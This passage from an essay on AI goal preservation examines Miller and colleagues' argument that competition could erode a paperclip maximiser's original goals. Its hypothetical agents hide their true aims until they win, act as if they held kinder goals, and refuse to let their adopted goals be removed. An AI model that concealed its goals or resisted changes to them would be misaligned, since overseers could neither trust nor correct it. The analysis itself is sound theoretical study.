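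However, this is a reason to stop *making* paperclips, not to stop wanting them. A patient paperclip maximiser could put everything into survival until the competition ends, growing as quickly as an agent that wanted only to survive, and then start making paperclips. So this kind of competition selects for behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. But if the competition never ends, the patient agent never makes any paperclips. Its allies may also ask what it will do if it wins, in which case its goals matter again.

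Even when the weight on original goals falls, Miller and colleagues think it would probably not reach zero. A paperclip maximiser would agree to new goals only if it expected them to lead to more paperclips, and goals that ignored paperclips would rarely do so. In their story, the machine ends up caring only slightly about paperclips, but it still makes them with resources that could have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

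This explains why such an agent wouldn't *choose* a weight of zero, but not why it would survive with a positive one. Suppose it has reached a weight of 1%, while its rivals have reached zero and are slightly more competitive. It would survive if it gave up the 1%, but it makes no paperclips either way, so it refuses to change and dies. A small weight can last only if the handicap it creates isn't fatal, so the second of the four conditions can't hold quite as strictly as stated.

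This also shows that goals can converge without any agent changing its own. If every agent kept its original goals and only those with suitable goals survived, the survivors would have similar goals, as they do when evolution selects preferences. So if the survivors of a fierce competition had similar goals, we couldn't tell from that alone whether they had changed them.

An agent could also lose an original goal for reasons unrelated to competition. It might satisfy the goal completely, or discover that the goal makes no sense, as when a machine built to maximise the number of souls in heaven concludes that there is no heaven.

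### Would the survivors all want the same thing?

Miller and colleagues stress that convergence on a single utility function is only a possibility. Different goals may be best in different places, such as near a black hole and in the empty space between galaxies. One master function might still specify the best goals for each place, though an agent might save memory by deleting the parts it didn't need.

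The best goals may also depend on what other agents want. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, the population will contain some of each, as with the tough and ordinary agents in the $100 bargaining game.

Convergence could even undermine itself. The argument for it assumes that the agents don't coordinate, but if they all came to value paperclips, they would have a common aim and find it easier to cooperate. If each came to value its own survival instead, they would have the "same" utility function only in the sense that two people who each want the last lifejacket want the same thing. They would still be competing.

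### Could agents compete with their goals intact?

Miller and colleagues' example assumes that agents can arrange cooperation reliably only through their goals. One objection is that this excludes the other methods already discussed, such as submitting programs that read each other's code or following functional decision theory. Bostrom's remark about acting as if one had kinder goals is a version of this objection.

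These methods can substitute for changing goals only where others care about how an agent will behave and not about the goals themselves. Even there, the effort needed to win trust matters in a hyper-competitive environment. If goals are easier to read than decision-making code, agents that change their goals will win trust with less effort, and the others will die. If both are equally easy to read, agents that keep their goals have no disadvantage. Miller and colleagues chose not to discuss decision theory in their paper, so they don't say which case is more likely, and the four conditions don't determine it. The conclusion that competition would destroy original *goals* is therefore weaker than the conclusion that it would force agents to behave alike.

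### Is this a change of final goals at all?

An agent that acquires guilt so that others will trust it does so for the sake of its original goals. We might therefore say that its final goals never changed, and that guilt is just a new means, like the chess robot's new opening. On this view, the promise game is no exception to goal preservation, because the agent serves U throughout.

But an agent gives up a means when it stops being useful. Guilt works only if the agent still cares about its promise after the partner has trusted it, when caring no longer serves U, and to care in that way is to have a final goal. The agent adopted the goal as a means but now holds it for its own sake, like a reluctant parent who comes to love the child.

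Someone could still say that the agent has kept U and merely bound itself to a rule, and its behaviour can't refute this. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in a world without self-modification, any rule of conduct is optimal under *some* utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the latest act follows the rule and 0 when it doesn't. We can therefore describe the same behaviour as following a rule or as pursuing a goal.

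The two descriptions imply different behavior if, after the partner has trusted the agent, a stranger offers to remove whatever is making it keep its promise. An agent that still has goals U, and is merely bound, will accept, because it can then get 8 instead of 5. An agent that dislikes broken promises will refuse, because accepting would lead to one. This agent is now protecting its adopted goals for the same reason that the chess robot protected its original one.
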